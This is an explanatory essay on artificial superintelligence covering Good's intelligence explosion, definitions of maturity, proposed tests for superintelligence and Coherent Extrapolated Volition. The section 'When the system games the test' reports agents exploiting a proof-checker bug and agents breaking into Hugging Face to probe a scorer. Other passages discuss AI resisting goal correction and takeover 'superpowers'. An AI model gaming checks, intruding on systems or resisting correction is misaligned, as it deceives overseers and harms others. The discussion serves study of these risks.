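# Artificial superintelligence: recognising it, bringing it to maturity, and surviving the period before

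## What superintelligence means, and what would make it mature

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical form of AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually every field, including physics and persuasion. Many people who write on AI safety think that a trustworthy ASI is worth reaching in the long run, and that the years before it are the dangerous part. The idea can be traced fairly clearly to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War.

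### Good's machine and Bostrom's definition

Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would be better designers still, and the process would repeat. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind, and he concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

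Irving John Good said that conclusion holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher Nick Bostrom reprinted the whole passage in *Superintelligence* (2014), but the copy in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* omits this last clause, which makes the conclusion appear unconditional. Most of the present dispute about ASI is about that condition.

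Good's argument is a sketch, and its weak point is the assumption that the improvement will keep repeating. A machine that designs better than people do will produce a better successor, but an explosion requires every round of improvement to make the next at least about as easy, and it requires chips, electricity and time for experiments to keep up. Good's premises don't establish that either condition will hold. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, which didn't happen. He was more accurate in expecting the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks.

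The word "superintelligence" has since displaced Good's term. In his 2014 book, Bostrom defined it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly all the fields that people care about. In an earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he ruled out Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it was clever in only one narrow domain and even there was not vastly better than the best humans. He also ruled out corporations and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person could, but they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and in many fields they do worse than one person. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

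The earlier paper sets a slightly different standard, comparing a system with the best human brains in fields that include "scientific creativity, general wisdom, and social skills". Telling whether a real system has met either standard is a separate and hard problem.

### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical person. It is like an office temp who can sort invoices on Monday, draft letters on Tuesday and answer customers on Wednesday, and do acceptable work each time. However, Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, found no agreed definition of the term. They point out that a phrase like "human level" may refer to the best person at a task, a person picked at random or an average over everyone.

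ASI has the same breadth at a far higher level of ability. A chess program on a phone is superhuman at one game, which it plays without tiring or blundering. A single ASI would outperform the best lawyer, chemist and negotiator by a similar margin.

Alignment means making an AI's aims and conduct match what its designers, its users or humanity want. Suppose a firm scores its automated telephone assistant on how short its calls are, and the assistant learns to cut off customers with difficult problems. Its scores improve, but it has become competent at the wrong thing, and customers are worse off. Designers, users and humanity may also want different things, which matters more as the system gets stronger.

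Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Eventually humans no longer take part. Good's argument depends on this process, and it is why Bostrom doubted that progress would stop at AGI. He compared progress to a train that is likely to run straight through "Humanville Station".

### Three things called mature

In this literature, "mature" describes quite different things, and a reader who confuses them will misread much of it.

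In one sense, a mature superintelligence is an AI system that has grown past the stage at which people shape and correct it. The idea comes from early work on "seed AI" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A seed AI is a program that starts small and improves itself, so its makers write only the beginning. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) compares this to growing up. Children start with simple rules of thumb for choosing between moral beliefs and use them to pick up better rules. Later they move knowingly towards consistency, factual accuracy and freedom from obvious bias. Yudkowsky's ideal AI would develop in a similar way until it took the right action even if all its programmers had got that action wrong. People would then have more reason to trust its philosophy than that of its programmers.

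Yudkowsky offered this as an ideal, without weighing its drawbacks. He did mention one possible drawback, that a system open to philosophical revision might have a more fragile morality. His design for reaching the ideal is best discussed with the question of whether good behaviour lasts as a system grows.

Maturity in this sense requires more than greater intelligence. In the earlier paper Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence could outdo people at moral reasoning, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning. He still held that its designers would have to set its original motives, and he thought a superintelligence could perfectly well have making paperclips as its only aim. Such a system might answer ethical questions very well without being guided by the answers. Some writers use "mature" to refer to ability alone. A review of Bostrom's book at Fourmilab compares the gap between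 humanity and "the first mature superintelligence" to the gap between yeast and humans. "Mature" there seems to mean fully developed in ability, which would include the paperclip maker.

Technological maturity, in Bostrom's sense, is the state of a civilisation that has nearly all the physically attainable capabilities. The term applies to a civilisation rather than to an AI. Humanity has not reached this state. For example, it cannot stop ageing, though no known law of physics forbids that. An ASI could bring technological maturity about sooner, since Bostrom expected the first one to quickly develop almost any technology that people can now foresee, from interstellar probes to scanning a brain into a computer. But a civilisation could have all these technologies and use them for war. A trustworthy ASI could also exist for some time before anyone had built the factories to produce them.

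The remaining use of "mature" describes a science. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argue in the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that alignment research is an immature field in the way alchemy was. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* they imagine a crowd of alchemists in the year 1100 with half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold. Having several plans doesn't improve the alchemists' chances, because none of the plans could have worked. Chemists and physicists can now turn tiny amounts of lead into gold, using knowledge of the atom that no alchemist had.

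Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is the Titan, the carbon-fibre submersible that OceanGate used for tourist dives to the wreck of the Titanic. The company fitted the hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and told critics that it would have warning of trouble. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in strain. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The Titan made a few more deep dives without trouble, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. OceanGate had the data but no theory for telling which readings meant danger. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI companies are in the same position with their safety measurements, and that researchers in a mature field would be able to predict what changes inside a system as it gets smarter.

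The Titan story shows that monitoring without understanding can fail, which is a narrower claim than the alchemy comparison supports. Useful work does not always have to wait for a theory. People built working steam engines well before thermodynamics, and vaccinated against smallpox before anyone knew what a virus was. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineering usually matures by trial and error, and they mention that early submarines often sank or exploded, but they object that nobody gets a second try after a superintelligence goes wrong. The disagreement is therefore about how much trial and error on weak systems can teach us about strong ones, which the alchemy comparison does not address.

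"Mature ASI" has no agreed definition. A workable one is a superintelligence that humans cannot correct, but whose values and judgement are sound enough for that to be safe. An immature system is an AI with some superhuman abilities whose goals and judgement people are still shaping and can still correct. These definitions deliberately leave out two cases. The first, which most of the safety literature is about, is a system that becomes impossible to correct while its values are still wrong. The second is a system that has sound values and remains correctable, in which case its makers lose little by keeping the controls on while they check it.

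The definition is hard to apply because it is hard to judge what counts as "sound enough", but it distinguishes ability from trustworthiness.

### Why people want it

Bostrom wrote that it is hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or help to solve, such as disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering. He thought it could offer people an indefinite lifespan by halting and reversing ageing. It could also help people work out what they really want, by estimating how they would judge an outcome if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think about it.

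Another of his reasons was protection from other dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology, which he considered a serious threat to the survival of intelligent life on Earth if people used it in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both it and the later arrival of superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help with the nanotechnology, so humanity has one major danger to get through instead of two. Good expressed a similar view in his opening line about survival.

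Bostrom called his paper a cartoonish sketch, and the benefits it describes are extrapolations. They assume that progress in medicine and the other areas is limited mainly by a shortage of intelligence. That is plausible for drug design but less so for poverty, where much of the obstacle is political. The protective argument also depends on superintelligence going well, which is in doubt.

The companies that build AI have moved towards this aim, though their stated definitions mostly concern AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Fletcher and Khan quote, describes "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a higher standard than matching a typical person. Google DeepMind's 2025 definition is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. In a 2025 statement for Microsoft, Mustafa Suleyman described AGI as the point at which AI can match human performance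 at all tasks, and Fletcher and Khan interpret the company as treating that point as an intermediate stage. Some firms now use the word "superintelligence" in their names. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence, and in 2025 Meta set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Companies also have a financial stake in these definitions. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, because their contract limited what Microsoft could claim once OpenAI had reached AGI. A company's announcement that it has reached AGI or superintelligence is therefore weak evidence on its own.

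### Why people fear the interval before it

MIRI's *The Problem* makes the bleakest case, that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds ASI with anything like current methods. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance at upward of 90% unless governments step in soon. MIRI reasons that developers train a neural network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals themselves, and have little ability to see what is going on inside. It compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced creatures that like sugar and fat. Those tastes served reproduction well enough until people invented junk food. A trained AI might likewise acquire goals that fit its training but depart from its makers' intentions once it has more options.

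People could fix that in a weak system, but they might not get the chance in a strong one. As Bostrom had already argued, an agent with a definite top goal has no motive to let anyone change that goal, because after the change it would pursue the old one less well. He meant this partly as good news, since a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly for the same reason, but a system with the wrong goal would resist correction. MIRI adds that many of the relevant faults do not appear until a system is strong enough to be dangerous, so developers would have to solve them on their first attempt with a dangerous system.

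The phrase "definite top goal" matters because Bostrom limited his argument to systems with an explicit goal structure. He said that it need not apply to humans, whose desires compete and shift. Today's networks have no explicit goal structure either. MIRI's answer is that carrying out long and difficult projects is nearly the same thing as pursuing a goal, whatever the architecture. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever an opponent interferes but always plays to win. This is a reasonable inference about very capable systems, but it is still an inference, and a figure like 90% is the judgement of a few people. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, said that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and in April 2024 he said that he actually thought the existential risk was above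 50%. Fears of this kind motivated the call for a prohibition on superintelligence that hundreds of public figures signed in October 2025.

ASI could be dangerous even if it never escapes human control. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the danger comes from the power ASI will confer and from lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thinks that many people dismiss the risk because they find a rogue machine implausible, and that much alignment work, though well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. In his early paper, Bostrom raises the related worry that the builders might make a superintelligence serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. Such a system would be aligned in one ordinary sense, because it would do what its designers wanted, but everyone else would still have reason to fear it.

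## How to judge whether a system is superintelligent

A company's own announcement is weak evidence that its system is superintelligent, so everyone else needs an independent test. Several exist, and they differ mostly in whom the system has to beat, from a single gifted person to any mathematically possible agent. The more demanding tests are also harder to run.

### Three forms

A system could get ahead of humans in more than one way, and Bostrom distinguished speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

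A speed superintelligence can do whatever a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A software copy of a competent accountant that ran a thousand times faster than her brain would get through a year's work in under nine hours, and it would make the same mistakes that she makes. Bostrom thought that hardware would allow much faster minds, since a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. We can't infer from this ratio of ten million how much faster a digital mind would think, because a brain has billions of neurons working at once.

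A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds whose combined performance, across many general fields, is far beyond anything that exists today. An example would be a million copies of a good all-round researcher, sharing what they find. It is weaker on problems that can't be split into parts. Ten thousand people can check an encyclopaedia for errors very quickly, but they can't do much to speed up a proof in which each line depends on the one before. Bostrom warned that such an organisation could be highly intelligent without being good or reliably wise.

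A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much smarter. It would understand some things that humans can't, just as a chimpanzee could not learn algebra even with a thousand years or the help of a thousand other chimpanzees. Quality differs from speed in practice, though in principle it reduces to speed, because a person with enough paper and time could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, including a superintelligent one. That person would die long before reaching a useful result, and would not be able to understand it.

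These forms tell an examiner what to look for. None of them has a pass mark.

### Beating a team of experts

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a test with pass marks. Its scale runs from level 0, for fixed office scripts, to level 5, for superintelligence. Level 4, "full AGI", requires a system to match human professionals in every family of tasks, which is harder than matching a typical person.

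For level 5, examiners sort tasks into families such as chemistry or contract law. They give the same tasks to the system and to a team of experts, with the same tools and price limits, and record how far ahead the system is on each task. For each family they then work out a standardised margin:

$$m=\frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the system's average lead over the experts, $s$ is the standard deviation of that lead from task to task, and $n$ is the number of tasks in the family. The system passes a family if $m$ reaches a threshold the examiners published in advance. Chojecki suggests 2, which is roughly the usual 95% significance standard. He asks for a pass in at least 95% of families and also in every one, and he admits that the second condition makes the first redundant.

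The table below applies the test to an imaginary system. All the numbers are invented. Scores range from 0 to 1, and each family has 25 tasks.

| Task family | System | Experts | Lead | Spread ($s$) | Margin ($m$) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 5.5 | pass |
| Programming | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 4.0 | pass |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 4.0 | pass |
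| Medical diagnosis | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 3.0 | pass |
| Contract law | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 4.0 | pass |
| Forecasting | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 3.0 | pass |
| Engineering design | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.5 | pass |
| Negotiation | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 3.0 | pass |
| Teaching | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.5 | pass |
| Running a shop for a year | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.0 | fail |

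The system is ahead of the experts in every family, by 0.10 on average. It still fails, because its small lead in shopkeeping could be luck, which leaves it with nine passes out of ten, a share of 0.90.

Suppose the examiners test the system on 100 shops instead of 25, and the lead and the spread stay the same. The margin doubles to 2.0 and the system passes everything, although it hasn't changed. This happens because $m$ measures how sure the examiners can be that there is a lead, and is a poor measure of how big the lead is. Given enough tasks, a system that was very slightly better than experts at everything would pass, but few people would say that it far exceeds human ability. The test therefore also needs to require a minimum lead.

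One of Chojecki's five further requirements helps here. It requires the system's overall index to be two fixed steps above its score at level 4. The other four concern whether its self-improvement is sustained, how well it coordinates and predicts, how much it produces per dollar, and how often it finds useful new tools. The cost requirement seems out of place, since it would exclude a machine that out-thought every living expert but was too expensive to run. The paper is purely theoretical, and Chojecki has not built the test suite or scored any real system.

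### Beating a whole research field

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar. It places AGI at the level of the median human but reserves "ASI" for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually everything people do. Its example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI should reliably do better than that group in perhaps a tenth of the time. For a group of twenty thousand, that means outdoing 200,000 person-years of work in about a year.

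Comparing an ASI with a crowd avoids an argument about what counts as one system. An ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, as today's language models already do, and it would be odd to compare all of them with one human expert. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are too narrow to qualify. Bostrom excluded Deep Blue for the same reason. A system that equalled human experts in every field without surpassing them would fall in between. Genewein and colleagues concede that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, but they don't name it.

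The comparison starts from 2010 because people get more capable as their tools improve, so "humans" alone is not a fixed standard. At the extreme, humans could match any ASI on any task by first building an ASI and then asking it for the answer. Ten years from 2010 is too short for them to do that. The date gives every examiner the same starting point, although the imaginary experts could presumably still invent things along the way, as AI researchers did when they trained the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012.

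Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system would count as an ASI if it did virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. In chess, for example, strong players could once improve on an engine's choices but now mostly make them worse. Genewein and colleagues do not adopt this definition, for two reasons. It could set the bar much higher, because people who use AI well may go on adding something far into the superhuman range. It could also wrongly suggest that people would have no role left, when they would still have to decide which results were worth having even if they could add nothing to the thinking.

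Genewein and colleagues accept that a benchmark built on their definition would be completely impractical. It would mean isolating twenty thousand experts for a decade with 2010 computers. A more practical substitute might be a set of old problems that a large field had already spent that much effort on and failed to solve. This would favour the machine somewhat, because it selects problems that humans are bad at.

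### The theoretical ceiling

Two of the paper's authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had earlier proposed a measure of intelligence that does not mention humans at all. It scores an agent $\pi$ by its average performance over every task that a computer could set:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

$E$ is the set of all computable environments, each with its own rules and rewards. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, which is at most 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The score is the sum of the agent's expected rewards across all these environments, with simpler environments given more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

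Hutter also described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as a guess about the world it is in, and gives each guess the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. As observations come in, it uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the guesses that predicted them. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward, averaged over all the guesses. Since its starting weights are the same as those in the formula, it maximises $\Upsilon$ itself, and no other agent can score higher overall. Another agent can still do better in a particular environment. For example, a program written for chess would beat AIXI at first, because AIXI would have to work out the rules.

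No computer can run AIXI. Finding $K(\mu)$ requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those programs run forever without giving an answer. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will stop, so the search may never end, and AIXI would need $K(\mu)$ for infinitely many environments. Programmers can write algorithms that approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each equal gain in intelligence.

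The measure has other problems as a test. AIXI is a method of learning, so it should be compared with the whole procedure that trains a language model, not with the finished model. The complexity of an environment also depends slightly on the programming language. This makes no difference in the limit, but it can reorder the short programs, which receive much of the weight. Finally, most computable environments interest no one. An examiner could keep only the tasks that people care about, but such a hard restriction would invalidate many of the theorems that show AIXI is optimal.

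The theory does provide a continuous scale on which the human level has no special place. Genewein and colleagues use this scale to justify their rough thresholds, arguing that if AGI and ASI are far apart on it, exactly where each begins matters less.

### What digital minds gain, and what limits them

Nothing in the theory suggests that progress would stop near the human level. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over brains, all of which grow with computing power.

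A digital mind can take in and send out information far faster than a human can, and current language models already read several books in seconds. With better hardware, it can think faster or follow more lines of thought at once. Its working memory can be much larger than ours, and it can memorise large parts of the internet. It can move to another computer, possibly while it is running. It can also be copied exactly, along with everything it has learned, so a hospital could train one radiologist and run a thousand copies when demand is high. Copies can pool what they learn, and identical copies can do this by averaging the changes that learning makes to their networks.

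Some of these advantages are less useful than they appear. An agent may not be able to learn how to act just from a recording of what another agent did. Neil Lawrence, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, goes further and argues that human intelligence owes something to our slow speech. Because people can say so little per second, they have to build deep models of the world and of each other to make themselves understood, and a machine without that limit may never need to. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up many human abstractions, so the argument is far from decisive.

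An ASI would still face firm limits. Signals cannot outrun light, so a mind spread over the whole Earth would need at least 67 milliseconds to send a message along the surface to the far side. Erasing information uses energy. Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately have to run in real time, so a study that follows patients for five years takes five years. Building things takes time and materials. An ASI would also not know whatever it could not measure precisely enough, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. Some mathematical problems cannot be solved by any procedure, and others would take impossibly long to solve.

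These limits rarely settle the questions that people ask, such as whether an ASI could cure ageing. For example, an ASI will not play provably perfect chess, because that would require searching through more positions than any computer ever will. But existing programs already play far better than any human by using good approximations. For other hard problems, it is often impossible to know whether a good approximation exists until somebody finds one.

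### The best systems of late 2026

In some fields, current systems already do things that no single person could do in the same time. Genewein and colleagues list several examples. OpenAI used AI to construct a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. It also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many of them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. AI translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. AI also found and confirmed nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel and drafted fixes for them. Some other results on the list are only candidates, including a claimed refutation of an important conjecture about how hard certain problems are to compute.

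AI systems are nearing the maximum score on fixed exams. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a corrected version. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported that the same model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around it and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. A score therefore depends on both the model and the software around it. A perfect score on puzzles that people can already solve shows that a system has caught up with people, but not how far it has surpassed them.

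The weaknesses are in long-running work. Genewein and colleagues name continual learning (picking up new skills after training without losing old ones), tasks that require keeping track of a very large amount of material, and robust planning. Extra thinking time helps, but the gains level off fairly quickly.

A more debatable weakness is originality. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing set of ideas, and creating a new way of thinking. Most AI achievements so far seem to be of the first two kinds. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested in 2025 that a true test would be to give a system what Einstein knew in the early 1900s and see whether it came up with general relativity. He thought the systems of the time would clearly fail.

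Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, attributes this to what the paper calls the "abstraction barrier". In his view, a system trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot discover new ones, because that takes a creature that experiences the world. The paper considers it highly improbable that a modern model trained on just as much text, but containing only science from before Newton, would arrive at relativity. This is an intuition, since nobody has run the experiment. The paper also allows that large groups of AIs might become superintelligent even if the barrier is real.

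By the broad tests, the best systems of late 2026 are immature systems with some superhuman abilities. They are very fast, but a speed superintelligence must do everything a typical mind can do, and they have trouble with continual learning and long plans. Groups of agents are a better candidate for collective superintelligence, at least in mathematics and software, where the work divides well and a computer can check much of the result. Nobody has scored a real system on Chojecki's scale, but it requires a pass in every family, which makes it hard for systems with known weaknesses to qualify. Genewein and colleagues' threshold looks even further off. A few of the mathematical results may resemble what a whole field could do in years, but the threshold requires this in virtually every field.

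### When the system games the test

All of this assumes that systems earn their scores without cheating. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the agents got stuck, one found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but had no way to stop the others. Something similar happened outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

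Genewein and colleagues think such incidents are unlikely to be isolated bugs. An automated examiner can check for the behaviour its designers expected, but it can miss the unexpected behaviour that a strong system under pressure will find. The problem gets worse above the human level, where people cannot check the answers, or at least not fast enough.

They see two ways forward. The first is to have computers generate tests with no upper limit on difficulty, which they could do by making AIs compete against each other or by producing steadily more complex puzzles, for example. Nobody yet knows how to build a finite set of such tests that measures general ability. The second is to set open-ended goals such as scientific progress, which are harder to exhaust but give slow, noisy results. Either way, the tasks must be difficult. Genewein and colleagues point out that people who were given an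 ASI and used it only for mundane tasks would certainly not recognise it.

### Many abilities, and ability without power

Some critics think that asking whether a system is superintelligent is confused, because they see intelligence as a bundle of different abilities rather than a single quantity. The uneven results of current systems support this view. Even on the Legg–Hutter measure, two agents with similar scores can be good at almost entirely different things.

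The AI researcher Ben Goertzel's 2015 review of Bostrom's book summarises the philosopher David Chalmers's reply to this. Chalmers argued that even if intelligence is a confusing mix of abilities, the case for an intelligence explosion still works so long as technology can keep raising some of the important ones. A claim of superintelligence doesn't need a single scale either. If a system is far better than expert teams in every family of tasks, we don't have to decide how to weigh chemistry against law. The weighting matters only when a system is strong in some areas and weak in others, as present systems are, and then a list of separate scores is more informative than a total.

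Goertzel preferred a deeper version of the objection, from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas. They see intelligence as open-ended self-organisation, in which a mind and its surroundings keep changing each other, rather than as the maximising of a reward. If they are right, the Legg–Hutter measure leaves out something important. But their account would be hard to use as a test, and a system that beat every expert team would still be a serious matter whether or not we called it superintelligent.

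A different question is whether more intelligence brings more power. Bostrom began from the fact that a fairly small improvement on the ape brain gave humans control of the planet. *Superintelligence 8*, notes from an online reading group on his book, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who pointed out that brains had grown much more before humans appeared, with no such effect. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a human to that between a human and a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

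One participant in the reading group took this further, arguing that people of 20,000 years ago had roughly our brains but very little of our power, and that what changed since then was accumulated culture. Another replied that those people had still spread over the whole Earth, which chimpanzees never did. Both have a point, and together they suggest that intelligence brings power when it can draw on a large store of knowledge and has the means to act. Modern AI starts with much of the written record, and its copies can share what they learn, so it wouldn't need thousands of years to build a culture. It has less access to factories, land and armies, though people may well give it more.

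Power depends on particular skills, so it makes sense to measure those directly. *Superintelligence 8* lists the six that Bostrom thought most important for taking control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He called an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. No current system clearly meets that standard. A program that finds a thousand holes in Linux is alarming, but defenders can run the same program and fix the holes, so the outcome depends partly on who else has similar systems. An AI with one or two superpowers could be extremely dangerous while failing every test of superintelligence above, particularly if it was good enough at AI research to acquire the abilities it lacked.

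## What a mature superintelligence should be for

A system could outperform every team of experts and still use its abilities to make paperclips, so someone has to decide what a superintelligence should be for. Doing what people ask is a seriously flawed purpose, though it is the obvious one.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have made humans serve them. The humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters, caring more about the kill than about their own safety. Then the ants start dying in large numbers. The humans were trained only on things that ants have concepts for, so they have never studied disease, and they keep building bridges while the colonies collapse. They aren't especially troubled, because they are still doing their jobs well.

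Conitzer wrote seven of these stories, each about a different way of directing the humans. In each he assumes the technical side works, so the trouble comes from the instructions. A superintelligence would have options that no human has thought of, just as no ant has thought of a fungicide, and instructions written in human concepts may fit those options badly.

### Humanity's considered wishes

In an older proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that the first superintelligence should start from what humanity would want if it had thought about the matter longer and better, rather than from what people ask for. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his "volition" is B, so a helper who knows where the diamond is would not help him by handing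 over A.

Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) applies this to everyone alive. The AI would model people's minds and estimate what they would want under a series of conditions that Yudkowsky specified.

The opening conditions are about improving each person's judgement:

- *Knew more* corrects mistakes of fact, such as Fred's about the boxes.
- *Thought faster* corrects poor reasoning. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.
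- *Were more the people we wished we were* removes desires that people disown. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. A look inside his mind shows that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan. His volition does not include the murder.
- *Had grown up farther together* puts other people back in. The AI should not model what each person would become alone in a padded cell.

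The remaining conditions are about what to do with the results:

- *Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges* means that the AI leaves options open when the answer depends on choices humanity hasn't made yet.
- *Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere* sets how wishes combine. This is not a majority vote, because a weak and confused preference of 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%.
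- *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* lets people decide which of their own desires should count.
- *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted* lets the whole procedure rewrite or replace itself.

Yudkowsky also named three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy. Spread is unpredictability. Muddle is self-contradiction, such as complaining whether or not you get a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. All three should weaken an instruction to do something much faster than an instruction not to. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the calculation becomes too chaotic, a young system should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

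To see how wishes might converge, suppose two villages share a river. The upper village wants a dam to water its fields. The lower villagers oppose it because they think it would dry up their wells. Some of the upper villagers would also enjoy annoying the lower village, because of a feud their grandparents started. If they all knew more, they would see that the wells fill from rain on the hills, not the river, and that the dam would flood the upper village's own pasture. If they thought for longer, they would realise that a low weir could water the fields without flooding anything. Most of those who enjoy the feud would also rather not enjoy it. Both villages would then want the weir, although nobody had asked for one.

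Yudkowsky also thought that kindness would help wishes converge. Two groups that hate each other want opposite things, so their wishes cancel out, whereas the wishes of people who love everyone, as Gandhi and Martin Luther King did, reinforce each other.

In his much darker example of conflict, 80% of extrapolated humanity turns out to be selfish and 20% cares about fairness. Someone proposes a rule that anyone with computing power may do anything with it, even create and torture conscious beings. The rule harms none of the voters and offends only the 20%. Their strong objection might block it if the 80% barely cared, since "no" counts for more than "yes", but it might well pass if the 80% felt strongly about their freedom.

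Yudkowsky then weakened even this protection. Within two days of writing the rules about combining wishes, he decided that they might not belong in the AI's starting instructions, because requiring broad agreement could make a bad procedure too hard to replace. But he accepted as "a real possibility" that a majority strong enough to rewrite the procedure could also take away the 20%'s vote.

He still refused to add a bill of rights. He thought he would get at least three of any ten rights wrong, and that imposing them would amount to taking over the world. His safeguard was a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome before launch and could switch the system off but not steer it. If the first attempt failed, the programmers might try another starting point, such as an idealised generic human with a push towards altruism. He would have allowed them about three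 attempts, because picking the best of sixteen would just let them get the outcome they wanted.

### Why not write the values in?

Yudkowsky preferred this indirect method to a list of principles for several reasons, the most basic being that a list preserves its authors' mistakes. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and programmers who copied only ten of them into an AI would leave it indifferent to the rest. It might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty, like the robots in the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*.

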